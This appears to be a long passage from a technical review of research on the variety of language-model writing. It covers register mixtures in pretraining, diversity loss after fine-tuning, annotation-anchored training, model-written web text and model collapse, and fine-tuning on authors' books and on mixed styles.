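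### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues tested what each register contributes by training a separate model on it. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with text repeated where a register was too small. Twelve models were each trained on a single category: the nine registers above, news, descriptions of things and people, and documents that are both instructive and informational. Five more models were trained on equal parts of several categories.

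A random sample of the whole corpus produced a better model than any single register except the hybrid of instructions and information, which did slightly better. All five combinations of registers did better still. The two best combined instructional, descriptive and opinionated text, and one of them also included narrative. Both beat a model trained on FineWeb, a popular filtered dataset. Among the single registers, news did surprisingly badly and opinion surprisingly well.

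The scores came from nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that none of these benchmarks measures poetic ability, which the lyrical model might be expected to have. They also didn't measure how varied the models' writing was, so the study is evidence that mixing registers can make models more capable, but not that it makes them less formulaic.

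The two goals could conflict. Adding forum discussions and speech to the best combinations lowered the scores, perhaps only because they displaced more useful registers. A developer who chose data by these benchmarks would leave out both, even though they contain some of the text least like an assistant's.

### Do base models match their training text?

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three families of open models with the text each had trained on. They took 20,000 openings of three to five tokens, each with the two to four tokens that followed it in the corpus, and had the model continue the same openings. They used one human continuation per opening because a corpus rarely repeats an opening often enough to provide fifty.

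They then subtracted the entropy of the openings from the entropy of the pairs of openings and continuations, which leaves the variety that the openings don't explain. Like the Vendi score, the measure uses similarities between embeddings and converts to an effective number of distinct outputs.

| Model family | Training text | Ordinary sampling | Top-p of 0.9 | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
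| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

With ordinary sampling, the models reached 88–92% of the variety of their training text. The shortfall is somewhat unexpected, because next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Wu and Farnia also found a shortfall in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

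The gap shrank when the model was given a longer opening. In a second test with longer passages, OLMo fell 6% short when it wrote 64 tokens after an 8-token opening, but only 1.5% short when it wrote 16 tokens after a 32-token opening. This fits Milička and colleagues' earlier finding that base models imitate style well when they have 500 words to continue.

Most of the corpus's variety seems to reach the base model. The base models' shortfall looks small next to the drop during Olmo 3's post-training, where Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of about two-thirds of semantic diversity, even allowing for the different measures. Some of the extra variety in the corpus may also be noise, such as boilerplate and typing errors. However, the passages are too short to show whether a model repeats its rhetorical figures or endings.

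### Larger models and closer fits

If base models learn variety from the corpus, larger ones should learn more of it. Springer and colleagues tested this with base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including genre, location, imagery and the main character's name. The diversity score is the entropy of those words, averaged over the attributes.

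Stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among instruction-tuned models. NoveltyBench had already reported such a decline for ordinary requests, and Springer and colleagues found it again when the models brainstormed ideas first. Asking for several different stories at once raised diversity and stopped the decline in Llama, but no prompting method closed the gap with the base models.

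Their explanation is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, models that predicted held-out fine-tuning examples better wrote less varied stories, and so did models that had trained on more examples. Both results make sense if the fine-tuning responses cover a narrower range of content than the pretraining corpus, since a model that learns those responses well also learns their narrower range.

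The released Qwen and Llama assistants were trained with preference optimisation as well as SFT, so the trend with size in those families can't be attributed to SFT alone. In the smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained with SFT only, diversity stayed about level as size increased, but it was always well below that of the base models.

They also varied the fine-tuning data. They built sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and did the same with 8, 12 or 23 narrator personas. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. Pretraining on varied text therefore did little to preserve variety when the fine-tuning set was narrow.

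### Annotation-anchored training

Springer and colleagues base a training method on their division of text into content (R) and wording (Q). For a prompt x, response y and content z, ordinary SFT trains the model to match

P\*(y | x) = ∫ R\*(z | x) Q\*(y | x, z) dz

where the asterisks mark the distributions in the fine-tuning data. Springer and colleagues want the model to match a different target:

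P\*ᵣ(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q\*(y | x, z) dz

Annotation-anchored training makes the model write down its choice of content before it writes the response. This allows the choice to be held fixed during fine-tuning, which isn't possible with an ordinary model because it never states the choice separately. The choice of content therefore comes from pretraining, while the wording still comes from the fine-tuning data.

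1. Before pretraining, a language model splits up the work: a program divides each document at blank lines, and the model writes a few tags for each piece. For a passage in which a woman leaves for the city, the tags include "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The new model trains on the tags and text together, with each set of tags placed before its piece, and so learns which content tends to follow from what came before.
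2. For fine-tuning, the annotating model tags every response in the same way. Each example then consists of the prompt, the tags and the response. The training program masks the loss on the prompt and the tags, meaning that it ignores how well the model predicts them and corrects it only on the response.
3. In use, the finished model reads a prompt, samples some tags, and writes a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

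Masking doesn't completely prevent the model's choice of tags from changing, because the same parameters produce tags and responses, but it preserved most of the variety. The table shows diversity scores for the stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
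| Anchored, but writing without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the gap closed by anchoring | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The main result of 85% comes from the largest model, and the benefit doesn't grow steadily across the three model sizes. It requires both sampling the tags first and pretraining on annotated text. Without the tags, the anchored models were about as repetitive as the ordinary ones. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to its level after ordinary SFT.

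Anchoring barely reduced the models' ability. At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 62.3% with anchoring and 62.4% without, and the anchored model did slightly better on school mathematics. Anchoring also made responses to three sets of chat prompts more diverse. In the experiment with restricted topics and personas, the anchored models' output depended much less on the variety of the fine-tuning stories.

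The size of the gain depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 labelled the stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter models, anchoring raised the score from 7.39 to 8.10 at temperature 1, half the increase the original judge measured. At temperature 0.6 the gain was much larger, from 5.07 to 7.13.

### What anchoring leaves out

None of the eight attributes describes phrasing, sentence patterns or rhetorical figures, so the scores don't show whether the prose became less formulaic. One of the published examples suggests that it didn't. Its tags specified a less usual setting and character, Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, but the story still opens with a formulaic phrase, "a quiet corner of the world where time seemed to bend".

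The method should produce this result, since it takes its wording from the fine-tuning data. The annotating model could choose tags for style and sentiment as well as content, so a developer could try to preserve stylistic variety by using more tags. But preserving the difference between two formal writers would require much finer descriptions than "style: formal". Nobody has yet tested such a scheme.

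The largest anchored model had only 2.5 billion parameters, and none of the models went through preference optimisation. That stage could narrow the choice of tags, particularly if raters or reward models give higher scores to certain kinds of content. A developer could mask the tags during that stage too, but would need to check that the reward doesn't change them indirectly.

The method also can't repair an existing model without more pretraining. Tagging the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days it took to pretrain the largest model. Tagging takes longer for a larger corpus but not for a larger model, because the same tags can be used for any number of models. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about 100 times as large, so tagging it would take that machine most of a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but would first want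 some evidence that the method works at full scale.

### How much of the web do people still write?

Any attempt to preserve the pretraining corpus's variety in the finished model depends on the corpus staying varied. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much web text now comes from models. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026 and corrected the results for the detectors' known error rates.

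By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A page that a model lightly edited counts the same as one it wrote entirely, so the share of model-written words may well be lower.

Sites with few links, such as those of small businesses, local groups and individuals, have changed the most. The share was 27.5% in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. Much of the web's unpolished and personal writing is on small sites, so the loss of variety could be larger than the overall percentage suggests.

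Even light editing by a language model makes people's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports that rewriting by a model reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. The experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT and drawn from the more than 880,000 texts in the study. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote the 2,000 texts under neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

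The complexity score averages five features, including the range of vocabulary, the share of words used only once and the distance between grammatically related words. Its variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and text type in the main results. The variance fell by half when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. It rose by 23% when the same model corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though that change wasn't statistically significant. The meaning of the texts barely changed.

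The rest of the 880,000 texts provide weaker evidence. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts from 2018 onwards, and found that variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. But variance in the abstracts was already declining before the release, and the amount of AI text in the news articles didn't predict later changes in variance. The models in the rewriting experiment are also old now, and a complexity score doesn't count stock phrases or lists of three. Still, the experiment shows that a human draft can lose variety when a model edits it.

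### When does training on model text remove rare patterns?

Model-written text can lose rare patterns by chance. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents for the next model's training set. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on those documents and copies their frequencies, the phrase is permanently lost. A training set of 50,000 documents would reduce that risk to under 1%, but even rarer phrases could still be lost, and the risk recurs with each generation. Real neural networks give even unseen phrases some probability, so the loss need not be permanent.

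Sampling settings can remove patterns much faster. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens at every step, however large the training set is. The effect of a low temperature compounds over generations of models. If a model uses two phrasings in a 70:30 ratio and each generation trains on text sampled from the previous one at a temperature of 0.7, the split becomes 77:23 after one generation and 92:8 after three.

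Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, tested the effect of temperature by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations. Sampling the training text at a temperature of 0.7 reduced variety on every measure, and 1.25 increased it on every measure. The measures disagreed in between. At a temperature of 1, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words after nine generations, but the most common words became less dominant. The effective number of word choices, calculated from how often two random draws give the same word, nearly doubled.

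The collision ratio would therefore have improved while the model lost rare words. Measuring only short passages could mislead in the same way. In one comparison, the share of distinct words in a 100-word passage rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while the vocabulary of the whole sample shrank by 43%. Srivastava found that fine-tuning on human text can also make rare words disappear while common ones become less dominant, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that a model was trained on model-written text.

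### Does keeping the human text solve the problem?

In the examples above, each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. Developers can instead keep the original human text and add model-written text to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) contrasts proofs that replacement eventually destroys all variation with results showing that training remains stable when text accumulates.

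A simple case shows why. Let a pattern have frequency p, and let each generation add N documents. Under replacement, the first generation adds a random error with variance p(1 − p)/N to the frequency, and later generations keep adding more until the pattern either disappears or takes over. Under accumulation, the second batch is only half of the collection, the third is a third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The total variance that all the model-written batches add is at most

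(1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) × p(1 − p)/N ≈ 0.64 × p(1 − p)/N

An unlimited number of generations therefore adds less random error than a single generation of replacement.

Other results sound more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed proportion of human text to each round doesn't prevent collapse, although adding enough does. These results are compatible with the case for accumulation, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, and a small share of human text in each round is a much weaker safeguard than keeping all of it.

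The larger problem for formulaic writing is that assistants, unlike the models in the simple case, don't reproduce the frequencies they learned. If post-training makes a model use a figure of speech ten times as often as people do, each batch of its text raises that figure's frequency in the collection, and the old human text only dilutes the increase. If each batch is as large as the original human text, that text makes up half of the collection after one round and a tenth after nine. Keeping the human text protects rare patterns from disappearing by chance, but it can't stop the average style from drifting towards that of assistants.

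The web is less extreme than this, since people still write most of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that there was almost no model-written text before 2022, so developers can also keep using crawls from before then. But those crawls don't cover later events, so for newer subjects developers have to either find the pages that people wrote or accept a mixture of human and model writing.

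## Does fine-tuning on one author's books remove formulaic phrasing?

Fine-tuning on one writer's books can replace an assistant's default style, at least in short passages. The main evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per writer.

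### How the experiment worked

The team chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and had three of them imitate each author in up to 450 words. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of the passage to write. The team gave the same instructions to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

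For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each copy to reproduce the excerpts from their descriptions. Because the description supplies the content, the model mainly learns the author's way of wording it. The team left the passages chosen for imitation out of the training data.

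Readers then compared a human imitation with a model's, without knowing which was which. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. In some comparisons, both groups chose the better-written excerpt, and in others they chose the one closer in style to the author's original passage, which they could also see. They made 10,920 judgements in total.

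### What readers preferred

The study reports preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the ratio is the odds that readers choose the model's excerpt divided by the odds that they choose the human one, so a value above 1 means readers prefer the model's excerpt.

These odds ratios look more extreme than the preferences behind them because each choice counts twice, as a win for one excerpt and a loss for the other. If readers choose the model's excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, although readers choose the model's excerpt less than three times as often as the human one.

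The table gives the odds ratios and, in brackets, the share of judgements that favoured the model. The prompting results are averages over the three models.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

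Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preferences on both style and quality. Among the 30 authors tested both ways, the model's share of preferences rose by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The larger gain for style makes sense because the training taught the models to imitate a particular author.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage in the style comparison because they had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts. The writers could choose whom to imitate and take as long as they liked, but they don't usually imitate other authors. Outperforming them doesn't mean that the model writes as well as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood.

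All the judgements about fine-tuning also depend on only 30 model excerpts, one per author. The team generated a new excerpt when the first one copied phrases from the original passage or left out required content. GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward constructions. The confidence intervals allow for differences between readers, but not for variation in the excerpts each model could produce. The style result would probably hold with other excerpts, since the model won most comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. The trained readers' preference for the models' quality is less certain, because the interval for their 58% runs from 52% to 64% even without allowing for that variation.

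### Clichés and AI detectors

Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram's 3% is one excerpt out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%, which would still be far below 97%.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that detectors may partly be detecting the style that post-training creates. The title of *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) suggests the same. The drop in detection is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning removed much of the assistant's usual style. But a model that wrote every passage in the same unfamiliar style might also escape detection.

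Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether clichés explained the readers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, two of the researchers separately marked the real ones, and the team kept the phrases that both had marked. Cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to these phrases, had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high detector scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that fine-tuning reduces the artificial features of the prose rather than merely hiding them.

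The conclusion is plausible, but the mediation analysis supports it only weakly. Pangram scores most human excerpts near 0 and most prompted ones near 1, so in the prompted condition its score mostly just shows which excerpts the model wrote. After fine-tuning, few human or model excerpts have high scores, which leaves little for clichés to explain. Even before fine-tuning, clichés explained less than 20% of the effect. The analysis also didn't cover rhetorical figures such as lists of three.

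The excerpts are more convincing. One passage, from a story by Junot Díaz, is about a man whose fiancée discovers he has cheated on her with fifty women. Gemini's version includes the phrase "a suffocating blanket of remorse", and all three trained readers thought the human imitation was closer to Díaz than Gemini's. The fine-tuned model's version has Spanish slang and asides such as "Let's be honest: You were sloppy." All three preferred it to the same human imitation, although one complained that some of its similes were overwrought.

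### Does a larger body of work help?

The fine-tuned models' success varied widely between authors. Readers preferred the model's style in 98% of comparisons for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tony Tulathimutte. They still slightly preferred the quality of the model's Tulathimutte excerpt, so the model had written a decent passage that didn't sound like him.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between these results and the amount of training text, which ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who has published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. The estimated gain in style was 0.9 percentage points per million tokens, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.7. Over ten million tokens, that interval runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 37, so thirty authors are too few to rule out a useful benefit from more text. The result does suggest that a writer needn't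 be prolific for the method to work.

### How the expert writers reacted

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the trained readers' judgements by majority vote and compares them with those of 131 lay judges. When the models were only prompted, the trained readers preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the model's excerpt in 62.2%. Lay judges preferred the model's excerpts on quality in both cases (56% with prompting alone and 68.9% after fine-tuning). The trained readers and excerpts came from the same experiment as the main result, so this analysis doesn't independently replicate it.

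In their written explanations, lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One objected to the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax, and they criticised passages that explained too much. They also agreed with one another far more often than the lay judges did.

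If the people who rate an assistant's answers for preference optimisation have tastes like those of the lay judges, they will favour prose that trained readers find clichéd. But lay readers won't necessarily have a strong preference for the default style. General readers also preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to human writing, and by a wider margin than they had preferred the prompted excerpts.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. They first sent each writer ten pairs of excerpts in which a judge had preferred a model's to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred a model's to another person's. One writer was "pretty horrified", and another had never thought that a machine "would be capable of style". Some doubted their own judgement, including one who suspected they had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

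In response, several writers placed more value on the process of writing and the experience behind it. Many feared for their livelihoods and wanted publishers to disclose the use of AI. The interviews covered only pairs that a model had won, so the writers were reacting to losing, and their comments don't represent their views of all the excerpts. One writer compared the sameness of AI prose to the "homogenizing impulse" of American writing programmes. If those programmes do make writing more alike, the human excerpts may have been less varied than excerpts from a broader group of writers would have been.

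### A new style is not the same as variety

Each fine-tuned model learned one writer's style and produced one excerpt for the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether any one model repeats itself. Thirty such models could together produce a varied collection even if each one were repetitive.

The models also worked from a detailed summary that specified the characters and events, so they couldn't fall back on stock characters such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In Springer and colleagues' terms, the experiment tested only the wording, not the content. The prompt for the fine-tuned models also named the author, so we don't know whether their style would change without that cue.

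Longer stories give a model more ways to be formulaic. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human stories with versions by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. A classifier that used only narrative features, such as the order of events and the ambiguity of characters' choices, separated human from model stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, where 100% means no errors. The score was 93.9% on stories edited to change their style.

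The models' stories tended to state their themes outright and follow a single tidy plot, while the human stories moved around more in time and left characters' choices more morally ambiguous. Russell and colleagues didn't test models fine-tuned on one author. Such models might learn some of that author's narrative habits, but a 450-word excerpt is too short to show whether they do.

The experiment shows that an assistant's default style isn't permanent. GPT-4o had already been through post-training, and a modest amount of further training changed its prose enough to win over trained readers. Testing whether one model can keep many styles available would require training it on a mixture of them.

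### Imitation by newer models

Fine-tuning might be unnecessary if newer models could imitate a writer from a few examples. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. An imitation counted as successful if its style embedding was close enough to those of the originals to suggest a single author.

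Five of the models succeeded 0–2.5% of the time. On average, their imitations were further from the target's style than one person's review is from another's. Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its output had 743 exact sentence matches with the sample reviews, compared with 58 between two sets of reviews by the same people. With the second prompt, which firmly prohibited copying, Gemini still reused 690 sentences.

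Other work also finds that prompting has limits. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested the same three 2024 models as Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompting them to imitate Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Classifiers could easily tell the imitations from the originals. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations also failed to fool authorship tests. However, Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled such tests up to 78% of the time, so results from simple prompts don't show the limit of what models can do.

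Methods that go beyond prompting have worked better, though none of these later tests involved fine-tuning a 2026 model on an author's complete works. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) adjusts a model's output along a few interpretable dimensions of style. In tests on four books, including *1984* and *Pride and Prejudice*, human judges rated its imitations above those of every competing method.

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to imitate Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. Its stories were 1,200 to 1,500 words long, about three times the length of the longest excerpts in the main experiment, and averaged 0.893 out of 1 for style. But the same automatic judge provided both this score and the training reward, so the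 model may have learned features that the judge scores highly without sounding much like the author. Rewarding closeness to a single book could also make the model's stories more alike, as a reward for helpfulness can.

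## Does fine-tuning on many styles make a model's writing more varied?

Fine-tuning a model on one author teaches it one new style. Fine-tuning on a mixture of styles should teach it several, and in theory the model would use them in the same proportions as the training data.

### What a well-trained model should do

If the styles in the data have frequencies p and the model uses them with frequencies q, the part of the SFT loss that concerns the choice of style is

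−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the data, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution q equals the data's distribution p, meaning the model uses each style as often as the data does.

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of answers written as sermons, news reports, forum posts and legal texts. The kinds of question are the same for all four styles, and the prompts don't mention a style. The model that fits this data best uses each style a quarter of the time, so two of its answers share a style 25% of the time.

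If every training prompt names a style, the model that best fits the data writes in the requested style every time, but it may keep its old default when a later prompt names none. A developer who wants variety in both cases could leave the style label off some training examples.

A model that fits the data poorly may fall back on wording that all the styles share. Suppose that at some point in a text, each of four styles uses its own distinctive word 60% of the time and a plain word, common to all four, 40% of the time. A model that doesn't keep track of the style can only match the average, which is 40% for the plain word and 15% for each distinctive word. At a temperature of 0.5, the plain word's share rises to 64%. In a model that keeps track of the style, the same temperature raises the distinctive word's share from 60% to 69%. A low temperature therefore strengthens a style that the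 model has learned well but weakens one that it has learned badly.

### Labelled styles in restaurant descriptions

An experiment with a much older and smaller kind of network shows how much labels can matter. Juraska and Walker (2018), in *Characterizing Variation in Crowd-Sourced Data for Training Neural Language Generators*, trained a network to turn lists of facts about restaurants into sentences. Crowd workers wrote the training data of about 42,000 descriptions, with more than eight for each list of facts on average, so the network saw the same content in several forms. About 14.5% of the descriptions emphasised a fact by putting it before the restaurant's name, in a phrase such as "With a 1 out of 5 rating".

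Juraska and Walker then marked the facts that each description emphasised in this way. In a separate version of the data, they labelled descriptions that contrasted two facts, such as being poorly rated but family-friendly.

| Training data | Requested style appears | Errors in the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (tested for emphasis) | 0% | 3.5% |
| Labels for emphasis | 97.9% | 5.8% |
| Labels for contrast | 49.1% | 8.3% |

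Without labels, the network began every description with the restaurant's name, but labels made it emphasise the right facts almost every time. It had more trouble expressing contrast, probably because contrast needs more complex sentences and appeared in only about 2,000 training examples. The network also made more errors with labels, although the crowd workers' own descriptions had an error rate of 8.5%.

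The unlabelled network may have learned the less common styles despite the 0% result, because Juraska and Walker used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence instead of sampling one at random. A network could give fronted phrases the right probability and still never produce one, because beam search would always choose a more common pattern.

Changing the mixture had some effect even without labels. When Juraska and Walker kept only the 17,500 descriptions with the more elaborate constructions, contrasts and fronted phrases appeared several times in the test output, which hadn't happened with the full data. They also trained separate networks that each learned only one style, from a single group of constructions and sometimes fewer than 2,000 examples. Between 97% and 100% of these networks' output had the intended construction, but the network trained on commands and modal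 verbs wrote many slightly incoherent sentences.

### When requested styles blur together

Large modern models can also blend the styles they learn. In *Semantic Flow Regularization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 170,000 replies in the voices of nine personas, for use on the Chinese platform WeChat. After ordinary SFT, changing the persona often changed only the greeting and left the rest of the reply nearly the same, a problem they call cross-style collapse.

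Their remedy adds a second task during training. At each point in a reply, a small extra network receives the main model's internal state and a random starting point, and learns to move that point to the embedding of the next stretch of text. For this to work, the main model has to represent early on where the reply is going, including its style. The developer discards the extra network after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

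The random starting point matters because a network trained with squared error to make a single prediction learns the average of the possible answers. If half the continuations lie at +1 on a formality scale and half at −1, its best prediction is 0, which matches none of them. With random starting points, some can lead to +1 and others to −1.

Peng and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure the overlap in words and phrases between the nine replies to each of 148 questions. Identical texts score 1. The table gives scores from the version that counts runs of up to four words.

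| Data and model | Ordinary SFT | With the extra task |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat replies, Qwen3-32B | 0.452 | 0.418 |
| PersonaChat (public dialogues), Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.233 |

The overlap fell by 8% on the WeChat data and 22% on the public data. On open-ended WeChat questions that invited opinions, it fell by more than a third. A language-model judge also rated the personas slightly stronger, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.24 after ordinary SFT. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 4.33 with only a description of each persona in its prompt, so prompting a strong model produced stronger personas than ordinary SFT on 170,000 examples did.

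The extra task mostly changed the beginning of a reply. By the third token, the model's internal states differed much more clearly between personas than after ordinary SFT, but by the twentieth token the two training methods barely differed. The methods also gave similar results at temperatures of 1 and above.

Peng and colleagues blame the standard training loss for the blending, but their proof about averaging applies to squared error. The standard loss is lowest when the model reproduces every style in the right proportion, so the blending must come from a failure to reach that minimum, for example because the nine styles share parameters or training stops too early. The main comparison also lacks overlap scores for the original model and for human replies, so it doesn't show whether SFT made the personas more alike or just failed to separate them. Each persona answered each question only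 once, so the scores measure how well the model switches styles on request, not how much its replies to the same request vary.

### Does more data bring variety closer to the target?

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han examine how errors in fitting affect variety. They use the collision ratio R, the model's chance of repeating itself divided by the target's. Suppose a developer trains many copies of a model on different samples of the same data. The average ratio is then

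E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here C(p) is the collision probability of the target p, V measures how much the probabilities vary between copies, and b is the bias, the difference between the average copy's probabilities and the target's. V and ‖b‖² are never negative, so they can only raise the ratio. The last term, 2 p·b, can be positive or negative, and it is negative when the average copy gives too little probability to the target's common responses.

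The table applies this to four styles.

| Target | Model | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 : 25 : 25 : 25 | 40 : 30 : 20 : 10 | 1.20 |
| 25 : 25 : 25 : 25 | 70 : 10 : 10 : 10 | 2.08 |
| 70 : 10 : 10 : 10 | 25 : 25 : 25 : 25 | 0.48 |

When the target is an even mixture, the last term is always zero, so any error makes the model too repetitive. This is true even if the errors cancel out across copies. If every copy uses one style 70% of the time, but a different one each time, the average across copies is balanced, but each copy has a ratio of 2.08. Since developers usually release only one copy, an even mixture in the training data does not guarantee an even mixture in the output.

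Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model's variety can be from the target's:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

C is the average similarity of two independent responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its values for p and q differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between those distributions. Because the two responses in a pair are independent, K is twice KL(p ‖ q), so C differs between p and q by at most √KL(p ‖ q).

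The result holds for any similarity measure between 0 and 1, so it would also cover a measure of style. SFT reduces the same KL divergence, so a model trained close enough to the minimum must have nearly the right amount of variety. For long texts, however, the model must get extremely close, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.01 per token, a 100-token response has a total divergence of 1. The limit on the gap is then also 1, which is no restriction. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for a 400-token response, the average would have to be below 0.000025 per token. A model could still do much better than the limit requires, but the proof guarantees little about essays or stories.

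Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers to a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth model's was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The ratios were also close to 1 when the models were compared with people whose answers they hadn't trained on.

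Fine-tuning on a small set of varied examples could make a model's writing less varied. One model's score on an American survey worsened from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before returning to 0.99. A developer who tried a few hundred varied examples and saw less variety might wrongly conclude that the approach doesn't work.

Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of 32 programs per problem. Two models began with less variety than the human programs and two with more, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level. This is good evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. But none of the human data was prose, and choosing from a short list of survey answers is far simpler than writing an essay.

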